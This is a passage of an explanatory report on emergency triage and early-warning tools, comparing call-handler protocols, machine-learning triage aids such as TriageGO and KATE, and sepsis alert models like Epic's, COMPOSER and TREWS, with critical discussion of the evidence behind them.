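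| | Call handlers using Pathways | Clinicians ringing back |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who went to an emergency department: share rated as needing care within 6 hours | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Patients admitted to hospital: share rated as needing care within 6 hours | 94.1% | 81.5% |
| Patients rated as needing care within 2 hours: share who went to an emergency department | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Patients the emergency department judged very urgent or worse: share rated as needing care within 1 hour | 52.5% | 23.2% |
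| The same very urgent patients: share rated as able to wait more than 6 hours | 5.3% | 16.4% |

Call handlers missed fewer of the seriously ill patients because they rated a great many people as urgent. Clinicians' urgent ratings were right more often, but clinicians told more of the sickest patients that they could wait. In earlier work on the same calls, Sexton's group had found that clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% and raised it for about 12%. Sexton and colleagues advise against relying on call handlers alone, which would send far more people to hospital.

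The comparison slightly favours the clinicians' ratings, because patients heard the clinician's advice last and people told to go to hospital are more likely to go. The sample includes only calls that Pathways had already passed on for urgent clinical assessment, so it provides little information about patients who were referred directly to an ambulance or told to stay at home. Some patients rated as able to wait may also have worsened after the call.

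Sexton and colleagues counted 1.7% of calls as possible undertriage, meaning that the clinician decided the patient could wait more than six hours, but the patient was then admitted, or rated very urgent or worse in the emergency department. Children under five made up 36.5% of the patients in the very urgent group. The odds of possible undertriage varied widely between clinicians. Calls of under five minutes had higher odds of a later admission than calls of 10 to 15 minutes, perhaps because the clinician had left some of the software's questions unanswered.

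## Machine-learning recommendations at the emergency department desk

The machine-learning tools that nurses use at the emergency department desk use everything the nurse enters and parts of the patient's existing record, whereas a question protocol uses only the information its questions cover.

Much of the evidence from live use concerns TriageGO, a tool developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins. Hinson (2023), an emergency physician there and one of the developers, wrote that their department replaced the ESI with the tool in 2017. According to Radiometer's *Study finds that new AI-enabled tool, TriageGO, is associated with improved triage* (2025), a company news release, the tool passed to the start-up StoCastic, and the medical technology group Danaher acquired it in late 2022. TriageGO is available only in the United States.

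### From vital signs to a recommended level

Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, list what goes into TriageGO: age, sex, how the patient arrived, five vital signs, the main complaint and active medical problems. Models built separately for each hospital then estimate the probability of three outcomes:

- Critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care.
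- Emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of the department's decision on where the patient should go next.
- Admission to hospital.

If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is above a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The recommendation appears within seconds, with a short written explanation of what raised or lowered the patient's risk.

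The tool uses a random forest, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article about it. A random forest averages the estimates of many decision trees, each built from a different sample of past visits. To give reasons for a recommendation, the software calculates how much each input moved the patient's estimated risk away from the average.

This worked example uses illustrative numbers and thresholds. A 70-year-old with heart failure walks in short of breath, breathing 28 times a minute. Suppose level 2 starts at a 5% risk of critical care or a 3% risk of emergency surgery, and level 3 starts at a 20% chance of admission.

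| | Breathing rate entered as 28 | Entered as 16 by mistake | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient's risk of critical care | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Age 70 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Shortness of breath | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Heart failure | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Oxygen saturation 93% | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Breathing rate | +1.9 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Everything else | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
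| **This patient's risk of critical care** | **6.6%** | **4.2%** | **4.7%** |
| Risk of emergency surgery | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Chance of admission | 46% | 38% | 41% |
| **Recommended level** | **2** | **3** | **3** |

One wrong number moves the patient from level 2 to level 3, and so does a missing value that the model treats as an average reading. In a real random forest, the other rows would shift too, because the trees use inputs in combination. The same error would not change the level of a patient whose risk was 15%, far above the threshold. Data errors matter most for patients near a boundary, and patients at level 3 can wait a long time.

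The explanation on the screen offers little protection against a wrong breathing rate, because it would still list age, breathlessness and heart failure and look sensible. But the nurse can see that the patient is breathing fast.

### KATE, a model trained on acuity levels

KATE, made by Mednition, predicts which ESI level a well-trained clinician would assign, rather than what will happen to the patient. It also reads the free text in the nurse's notes and distinguishes "chest pain" from "denies chest pain".

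*Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment* (Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a model built from 166,175 visits to two US hospitals and the triage levels that nurses had assigned. Because nurses make many errors, three experts reviewed 19,652 records in which the model and the nurse disagreed. The experts changed the nurse's level in 59% of these records, and the team trained the model on the corrected records together with the rest.

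The test used 729 other visits, for which three clinicians agreed on the correct level without seeing the nurse's choice.

| | KATE | Triage nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 75.9% | 59.8% |
| Undertriage, all patients | 9.7% | 19.8% |
| Overtriage, all patients | 14.4% | 20.4% |
| Undertriage, patients who should have been level 2 | 20.0% | 57.9% |

The level 2 result matters most because these patients may deteriorate in the waiting room. KATE undertriaged 29 of the 145 level 2 patients, while the nurses undertriaged 84.

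The test favoured KATE in some ways. The study's clinicians both corrected the training records and decided the right answers for the test, so KATE, unlike the nurses, had learned how this panel reads the ESI. The team dropped 71 of the 800 test visits because the notes had too little detail or the clinicians could not agree, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. Mednition funded the work, and all but one of the authors were its employees or contractors.

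Nurses at UMass Memorial Health, a Massachusetts hospital group, have used KATE since February 2023. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* reports that KATE also flags data-entry errors, so nurses can correct them before a doctor sees the patient. This should help with a breathing rate typed as 160, but the tool is less likely to catch a 28 typed as 16, because 16 is a normal value. KATE can also bring up history that a patient does not mention. Ken Shanahan, the group's senior director of emergency medicine, gave the example of someone with a fever who doesn't mention having sickle cell disease.

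Shanahan also described a nurse who disagreed with KATE about how ill a patient was. About 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure, and the nurse concluded that the tool had been right. The story helped to win over sceptical staff, but it is little evidence of how often KATE is right, because nobody retells the cases in which a nurse disagreed and the patient was fine. More usefully, Shanahan reported that accuracy in assigning ESI levels rose from about 55% to between 65% and 70%. UMass was running other improvement projects in its emergency departments at the same time, so KATE may not account for the whole increase. The group has since decided to extend KATE to seven emergency departments, according to *UMass Memorial expands AI triage tool to 5 more hospitals* in Becker's Hospital Review.

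### Three departments before and after TriageGO

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of a machine-learning triage tool in live use. It covers 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system, in the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department introduced TriageGO. Nurses saw the tool's recommendation, recorded whether they agreed, and assigned their own level. The shares for levels 1 and 2 are calculated from visit counts reported by Levin and colleagues.

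| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Critical-care patients recognised at triage | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Emergency-surgery patients recognised at triage | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

For every 1,000 patients who went on to need critical care, nurses recognised 43 more than before and still missed 169. The number of patients rated level 1 or 2 barely changed, from 22,769 to 22,721, although total visits rose by about 9%, so the improvement did not come from rating more patients as urgent.

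Emergency surgery was one of the outcomes the tool was built to predict, but nurses did not get better at recognizing patients who needed it and still missed about six in ten. A likely reason is that someone with appendicitis, for example, can have nearly normal vital signs at the desk.

The biggest change was at the other end of the scale, where the share of patients in levels 4 and 5 rose by almost half. This was part of the tool's purpose. Levin, a co-developer, says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* that it helps nurses "confidently identify a larger group of those low risk patients". Departments can send these patients to a fast-track area, where they don't occupy a bed.

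Moving so many people down the scale also raises the main safety question. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?*, chest pain became more common among low-acuity patients. Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the department, and the critical-care measure covers only those who reached intensive care or died in hospital. If a nurse placed someone in level 4, a doctor sent them home, and they died two days later, the study would not have counted an error.

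Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses who often agreed generally performed better than the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed always performed worse. A nurse's performance can differ from the tool's only in cases where they choose different levels. In those cases, the nurses who often agreed with the tool seem to have mostly made better choices than it did, and those who seldom agreed seem to have mostly made worse ones.

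Making nurses agree with the software more often would not necessarily improve their triage. Taylor and colleagues point out that the high-agreement nurses may have been better at triage with or without the software. A skilled nurse and a reasonably accurate tool will often reach the same answer independently. To find out whether the advice improved decisions, a study would need to record the triage level each nurse chose before seeing the recommendation, and why they accepted or rejected it.

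### What a before-and-after study can establish

The study shows, as a test on old records cannot, that nurses in three busy departments could use the tool for months and that recognition of critical illness was better while they did. It is much harder to establish that the tool caused the improvement, because anything else that changed between the periods with and without it could have contributed.

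Seasonal differences are one problem with the before-and-after comparison. The departments introduced TriageGO at different times between 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023. For a department that started on the first date, the "before" period ran from late November to mid-May, through a pandemic winter, and the "after" period from mid-May to mid-November. A department that started on the last date would also have compared a mostly winter period with a mostly summer one. Winter brings more chest infections and summer more minor injuries, which could change both the share of patients in the low-acuity levels and how easy it is to spot the critically ill. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal trends may have affected the results.

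After adjusting for known differences, the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of the 19-minute fall in the typical stay to the tool, but they could adjust only for what they measured. Critically ill patients also left for critical care more than two hours sooner, though much of that wait is usually for a free bed on another ward, which a triage recommendation does not provide. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026), a summary for clinicians, uses causal language that the study's design does not support.

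Funding from the tool's maker is another reason for caution, because a maker has an interest in which outcomes researchers choose and how long they follow patients. The funding doesn't make the figures wrong, and the researchers did publish the disappointing surgery result. Hinson, one of Taylor's co-authors, helped to develop the tool. A companion paper, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), has seven authors, three of whom list an affiliation with Beckman Coulter, the Danaher company whose products include TriageGO.

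Levin and colleagues used the same visits to estimate the tool's financial value to a hospital. They attributed 7,795 additional visits to capacity created by faster care. They estimated that operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if costs rise with every visit. Both estimates depend on the tool having caused the change, and visits may have risen anyway as the pandemic eased. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that any remaining confounding would also affect their estimates.

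Comparing departments with and without the tool over the same months would control for seasonal differences, as would assigning patients at random. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* describes a trial that randomised 18,000 adults at one hospital to the ESI, the Manchester Triage System or triage supported by Infermedica software. Complications affected 4.42% of patients in the software group and 10.25% in the Manchester group, and the odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the software. Such large differences are hard to attribute to the triage method alone, and the researchers say they could not firmly establish cause.

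### How the recommendations go wrong

Missing vital signs are harder to handle than the worked example suggests, because a blank can mean very different things. A nurse may skip the blood pressure reading for a patient with a sprained finger because it doesn't matter, or for a dying patient because there is no time. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, a study of three models in Lille, Lansiaux (2026) filled blanks with the median from the training data, which makes a patient look typical. KATE counts the missing vital signs and uses the count as an input. But Ivanov and colleagues excluded records with four or more missing, so their test provides little evidence about patients who were too ill to measure.

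A second source of error is the outcome a model learns to predict. A model trained on deaths and intensive care rates patients as low-risk if they need urgent treatment but soon recover, such as those with anaphylaxis or an opioid overdose. Ivanov and colleagues give this as a reason to train on acuity levels instead. Admission is an even weaker proxy for urgency. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that only 38.6% of level 2 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York were admitted. TriageGO limits this error by using admission only to separate levels 3 to 5.

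Training on acuity levels avoids that problem, but the model can learn the mistakes of the nurses who assigned them. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage*, a study of 133,198 patients, describes a model trained to reproduce the levels on Korea's five-level scale, and notes that agreement between staff using such scales is often only moderate. If nurses habitually rated chest pain as less urgent in women, the model would learn to do the same, and it would still score well when tested against those nurses' decisions.

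Expert review can remove some of these errors, but KATE's reviewers looked only at records where the model disagreed with the nurse. They left about 87% of the usable records unreviewed. If nurses regularly undertriaged one group and the model had learned to do the same, the two would agree and nobody would check the record. Ivanov and colleagues left ethnicity and social status out of the model and suggest that this may reduce bias, but they compared its accuracy by hospital, age, acuity level and type of illness, not by race.

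TriageGO also leaves out race, because its developers did not want it to repeat past patterns of unequal treatment. This only partly prevents bias. For example, Hinson told Brooks (2024), in *Triage*, that predictions may be less accurate for an ethnic group whose recorded medical problems have more gaps. The team therefore checks accuracy by group at each deployment, and found it equal across groups in the Johns Hopkins system.

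That check compares predictions with recorded outcomes, which also depend on human decisions. If doctors had been slower to send some patients to intensive care, a model that rated those patients as lower risk would look accurate. Sax and colleagues, who found higher undertriage among Black patients at Kaiser Permanente, are building a model there from more than six million visits. The team will examine each input for bias and favour models with the least biased inputs, according to *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, from AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare research.

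Models have few examples of rare emergencies to learn from, and researchers have few to test them on. Level 1 patients made up 0.22% of visits at one KATE hospital and 0.64% at the other. The test set contained five of them. KATE identified three and the nurses identified none, but five patients are too few to support any conclusion. The KATE team also removed details that seldom appeared in the records. This is normal practice, but it may remove details as rare as a recent operation on the pituitary gland, like the one Muluembet Yohanes had.

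The Lille study shows how a small sample can mislead. Of 73,236 visits, only 657 had the recordings and data the models needed, and only four of those were in the most urgent category. Lansiaux reports 90% exact agreement with expert triage for the best model. But the same model scored perfectly on the patients used to train it and only about 0.5 on those held back for validation. This is a sign of overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new patients.

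Even a well-trained model may do worse in another hospital, where the patients, the wording of notes and the reasons for admission all differ. Although KATE was trained on data from both of its test hospitals, it was right for 79.9% of patients at the community hospital but only 71.7% at the trauma centre. Two of the three clinicians did clearly better there, with about 81% each.

TriageGO's developers respond to this by building a model for each site, which Taylor and colleagues suggest may be how such tools work best. A hospital that buys TriageGO therefore gets a new model with its own thresholds, not the one from the Yale study. The hospital needs to test that model on its own patients before relying on it and keep checking it afterwards.

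### How well the models rank patients

Despite these weaknesses, studies have found fairly consistently that models are good at ranking patients by risk. Ashour and El-Banna's October 2026 meta-analysis pooled four studies and found an average area under the curve (AUC) of 0.874, which means that about 87 times in 100, a model would rank a critically ill patient above one who was not. Four studies also compared models directly with other triage methods, and the models' AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

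The four pooled studies differed a good deal. Ashour and El-Banna calculate that a new study in a similar setting would probably find an AUC between 0.803 and 0.922. At the lower end, the model would put the wrong patient first about 20 times in 100, and at the upper end about 8 times. Only two studies covered children, which was too few to pool.

A model that ranks patients well can still make bad recommendations. If a model doubled its risk estimate for every patient, their order and the AUC would stay the same. But the patient in the worked example whose breathing rate was wrong would go from 4.2% to 8.4% and cross the threshold for level 2, and many patients who did not need level 2 would cross it too. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes, such as whether 5 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 5% become critically ill. Tools like TriageGO depend on calibration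 because they turn probabilities into levels. Ashour and El-Banna found that studies often reported calibration poorly and that few tested their models at other hospitals.

Nover and colleagues provide rarer evidence by directly comparing nurses and a model on the same patients at working thresholds. In September and October 2024, 574 triage nurses at six Mount Sinai hospitals recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted. The researchers compared the nurses' answers for 46,912 visits with predictions from a model trained on earlier visits. The nurses' counts below are calculated from the published rates.

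| | Admitted patients identified | Admitted patients missed | False predictions of admission | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | about 5,910 | about 3,210 | about 5,400 | 52.2% |
| Model, threshold 10% | 8,607 | 516 | 16,026 | 34.9% |
| Model, threshold 30% | 6,455 | 2,668 | 4,195 | 60.6% |
| Model, threshold 50% | 4,137 | 4,986 | 1,230 | 77.1% |

At a threshold of 30%, the model identified about 540 more of the admitted patients than the nurses did and made about 1,200 fewer false predictions of admission. Its overall accuracy was highest at a threshold of 50%, at 86.7% compared with the nurses' 81.6%, but it missed more than half of the admitted patients. A hospital planning beds might accept that miss rate in return for fewer false predictions, but a triage desk could not accept a similar rate for critical illness.

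The model's predictions were not fully independent of the nurses' judgment, because its inputs included the nurse's triage note and the ESI level the nurse had assigned, which was one of its three strongest predictors. It also used race, which the makers of TriageGO and KATE deliberately left out. The model ran separately from the nurses' work, so the study does not show what they would have done with its predictions. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), a summary for doctors, credits the tool with reducing workload, which the researchers did not measure.

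Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's lowered accuracy slightly, from 86.7% to 86.2%. But the method of combining them was crude, because each nurse's answer counted only as a yes or no, and the Mount Sinai nurses had no way to record how sure they were. An earlier study that Nover and colleagues cite found that nurses did better than an objective score when they were confident about an admission, and its researchers suggested letting the nurse overrule the score in those cases.

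## Sepsis and deterioration alerts

TriageGO and KATE make a recommendation based on what a nurse can find out in a few minutes. The patient may then get worse during hours in a waiting room or days on a ward, and hospitals use sepsis and deterioration alerts to detect this. The alert software keeps recalculating each patient's risk, and every recalculation is a chance to detect deterioration or raise a false alarm.

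### From a new result to a treatment protocol

COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts sepsis. Researchers at the University of California San Diego built it and run it in the university's two emergency departments. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, describe how it produces an alert:

1. Vital signs, test results, medicines and long-term illnesses go into the patient's electronic record.
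2. Once an hour, the software collects this information and computes a score for the risk of sepsis in the next four hours.
3. If the score is above the threshold and staff have not already started the sepsis protocol, an alert appears when a nurse has the patient's chart open. It lists the main reasons for the score.
4. The nurse picks one of three answers: no infection suspected, treatment already in progress, or "will notify MD immediately".
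5. The software then raises no more alerts about that patient for 8 or 12 hours, depending on the answer.

If the doctor agrees, the sepsis protocol starts. In San Diego it includes blood cultures, a test for lactate (which rises when organs are short of oxygen), antibiotics within three hours and a large volume of intravenous fluid. The protocol can be wrong for a particular patient. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a Nevada nurse who refused to give the fluid to a woman with failing kidneys.

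Other hospitals set up these steps differently. Duke University's hospitals use a model that pulls new data every 20 minutes and predicts deterioration over the next 12 hours, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. At RWJBarnabas, a New Jersey hospital group, the software alerts a rapid response team instead of relying on the bedside nurse, according to NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*.

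Any of these steps can cause a delay. A blood test cannot raise the score until the laboratory reports the result, and an alert that depends on an open chart has no effect until someone opens the chart.

### What the threshold changes

When a score keeps changing, the threshold affects both whether and when an alert appears. A worsening patient's score tends to climb, so it crosses a high threshold later than a low one. The numbers below are illustrative and assume 1,000 hospital stays, 50 of them with sepsis.

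| Threshold | Sepsis cases flagged | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms | Typical warning before sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 38 | 24 | 1 hour |
| 8 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 3 hours |
| 5 | 40 | 10 | 300 | 6 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 12 to 8 finds 13 more patients, with about six extra false alarms for each. Lowering it again to 5 finds 15 more, with about 13 extra false alarms for each. The ratio worsens because higher thresholds already catch the patients who are easiest to distinguish, and each further reduction adds more people who only look a little unwell.

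Real hospitals face the same choice. TechTarget reports on a five-hospital study of a sepsis model made by Epic, the medical records company. At higher thresholds, the model was more specific but missed more cases and raised its alerts later than two older checklists.

The same threshold can also act as a low one for older patients and a high one for younger patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, using a threshold of 25. Among patients over 69, it flagged 67% of those who developed sepsis and 32% of those who did not. Among patients under 34, it flagged 35% of those who developed sepsis and less than 1% of those who did not.

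### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model combines data from the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. The model's area under the curve was 0.63. The table is calculated from their published counts.

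| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert.

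Many of the 843 correct alerts would not have helped either, because staff were already giving those patients antibiotics promptly. Only 183 alerts, one in 38 overall, were for patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics. At most, the alerts could have led to earlier antibiotics for those patients, but staff might have ignored some alerts or received them too late.

Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, gave two reasons why Epic's own figures looked so much better in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to identify sepsis from the cases clinicians recognised, not the ones they missed.

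Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the set-up hypothetical and said the threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, not ward nurses and doctors. It added that each hospital needs to tune the model first, and that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

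The point about the 183 patients is fair, and some hospitals might accept 38 alerts for each of them. The argument about the threshold is weaker, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more than 67% of the sepsis cases. The setting was also realistic. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen 6 for its live alerts and that Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8.

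The Epic sepsis model has also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and found an average area under the curve of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and other chronic illnesses were more common.

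### Alerts that come after treatment has begun

A correct alert can be useless if it arrives after the doctor has acted. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2.00 pm and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. Antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, so its score rises above the threshold at 2.15. At 2.55 the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A study that compares the alert with the formal definition will count this as 40 minutes' warning, although the doctor acted 15 minutes before the alert.

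Researchers call this label leakage because the data the model uses contains information about the answer. Kamran and colleagues measured its effect by scoring the first version of the Epic model in three ways on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
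|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the model ranked patients no better than chance. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the definition of sepsis, so the distinction affects most of these patients.

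Some of the drop occurs simply because fewer test results are available early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. An order for a lactate test also does not prove that a doctor suspected sepsis. But hospitals buy sepsis alerts for those early hours, so the drop matters whatever its cause.

*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported 0.87 as the share of high-risk patients the model correctly identified. The actual share was 79%, and it included alerts raised after treatment.

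In reply to this study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's that hospitals using the same model had published reductions of 44% in the odds of dying from sepsis, with antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. Boussina and colleagues also mention a small randomised project at one hospital in which patients had more days alive and out of hospital when staff received Epic's score. These results do not contradict the Michigan ones, because a poor predictor can still be useful if it makes staff look again at a patient or speeds up an order they were about to place.

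A more recent result for an Epic sepsis model is harder to take at face value. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared the 14 months before one health system switched on the alerts with the four months after. Mortality among all inpatients was 1.21%, a third lower than the expected 1.82%. But according to the University of Michigan, about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. Better sepsis care could explain the whole reduction only if the alerts prevented nearly every sepsis death, so something else probably changed too.

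### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022, designed to address criticisms of the first version. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Those figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent test so far. It covers 227,091 emergency and inpatient stays at four health systems, each of which had retrained the model. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model identified 60% of sepsis cases.

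| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead over clinicians, when the alert was correct | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

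The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and it kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Epic therefore seems to have largely fixed the timing problem, but the false alarms remain. A nurse at Michigan would see 35 alerts for every case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. A hospital there that used Emory's threshold of 37 would also miss well over 40% of its sepsis cases.

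The study probably overstates the model's performance. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no count available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and include some of those for whom emergency triage matters most.

Clinicians also saw the alerts during the study. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis, which requires both, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small.

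The Boston study by Tuttle and colleagues avoids that problem because it was a silent trial, in which the software scored live patients without showing staff the results. With no retraining, the model had an area under the curve of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. Correct alerts typically came two hours before sepsis.

### TREWS and the staff who answered quickly

Johns Hopkins and the company Bayesian Health developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, which ran at five hospitals in Maryland and Washington, DC. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts from 469,419 patient visits. Staff recorded an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The system found 82% of sepsis cases.

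These figures are much better than those for Epic's first version, but they aren't directly comparable. A clinician who confirms sepsis has already seen the alert and may be influenced by it. At one hospital, TREWS was also set, at clinicians' request, to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which should reduce false alarms but gives up some of the earliest warnings.

The main claim for TREWS is that it saves lives. Physician's Weekly summarises a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Among patients whom the system also marked as high risk, the difference was 4.5 points (Medical Xpress, 2022). Smith, in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*,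 reports that prompt confirmation was associated with a first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner.

But every patient in this comparison had an alert. The study compares patients whose clinicians responded promptly with patients whose clinicians dismissed the alert, confirmed it late or never opened it. There are several reasons why the second group might do worse even if TREWS did not exist:

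- Staff on an overstretched ward answer alerts late and do everything else late as well.
- Patients with unusual symptoms are harder to diagnose, so doctors may dismiss the alert and also start treatment late.
- Clinicians who are quick to check an alert may be quick to notice a sick patient without one.

The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how they presented, but hospital records do not show how busy the nurses were. The study could also understate the benefit of a fast response if staff respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. It therefore supports acting quickly on a correct alert, but it cannot show how many deaths TREWS would prevent, because that requires a comparison with patients treated without it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) overstates the evidence by describing the study as a trial that showed reduced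 mortality. Several of the study's researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health.

### COMPOSER before and after

The San Diego researchers compared care with and without their tool, COMPOSER. They studied 6,217 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before it went live in December 2022 and the 145 days after.

Unusually, the model can decline to give an answer. It compares each patient's data with its training examples and labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). A mistyped vital sign may then produce no alert instead of a false one, but a patient with a rare illness may also get no warning.

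After the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with an expected 11.4%. Boussina and colleagues estimate that 22 more patients survived over five months. Staff also completed the full sepsis protocol for 53.4% of patients, compared with an expected 48.4%.

The 1.9-point difference is measured against expected mortality. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, and it fell by 0.8 points. The rest of the difference comes from a statistical model that predicted a rise, based on the season, how ill patients were and other factors. The prediction may well be right, since the period after the launch was mostly winter, when sepsis patients do worse. But the size of the benefit depends on this prediction, which had a wide margin of error, from 9.8% to 13.0%. Only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall in deaths. The study also did not examine harm to patients without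 sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

Randomised evidence on sepsis alerts is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of emergency department alerts looked at outcomes or treatment in practice. One was a single-centre randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert and about 60% without it.

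### CONCERN and the nurse's worry

The largest randomised trial here tested CONCERN, a system that predicts deterioration in general from how nurses document care. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient checks on them more often and at odd hours, for example by taking an extra set of vital signs at 2 am. The software detects these patterns and shows the whole team an hourly score of green, yellow or red.

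Epic's first model also picked up on clinicians' suspicions. This was its main fault, because an alert adds nothing once a doctor has ordered antibiotics. A red score is more useful when a nurse is worried but hasn't yet persuaded anyone, since it may bring a doctor to the bedside. Casey (2025), in *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, reports that CONCERN predicted deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than typical methods.

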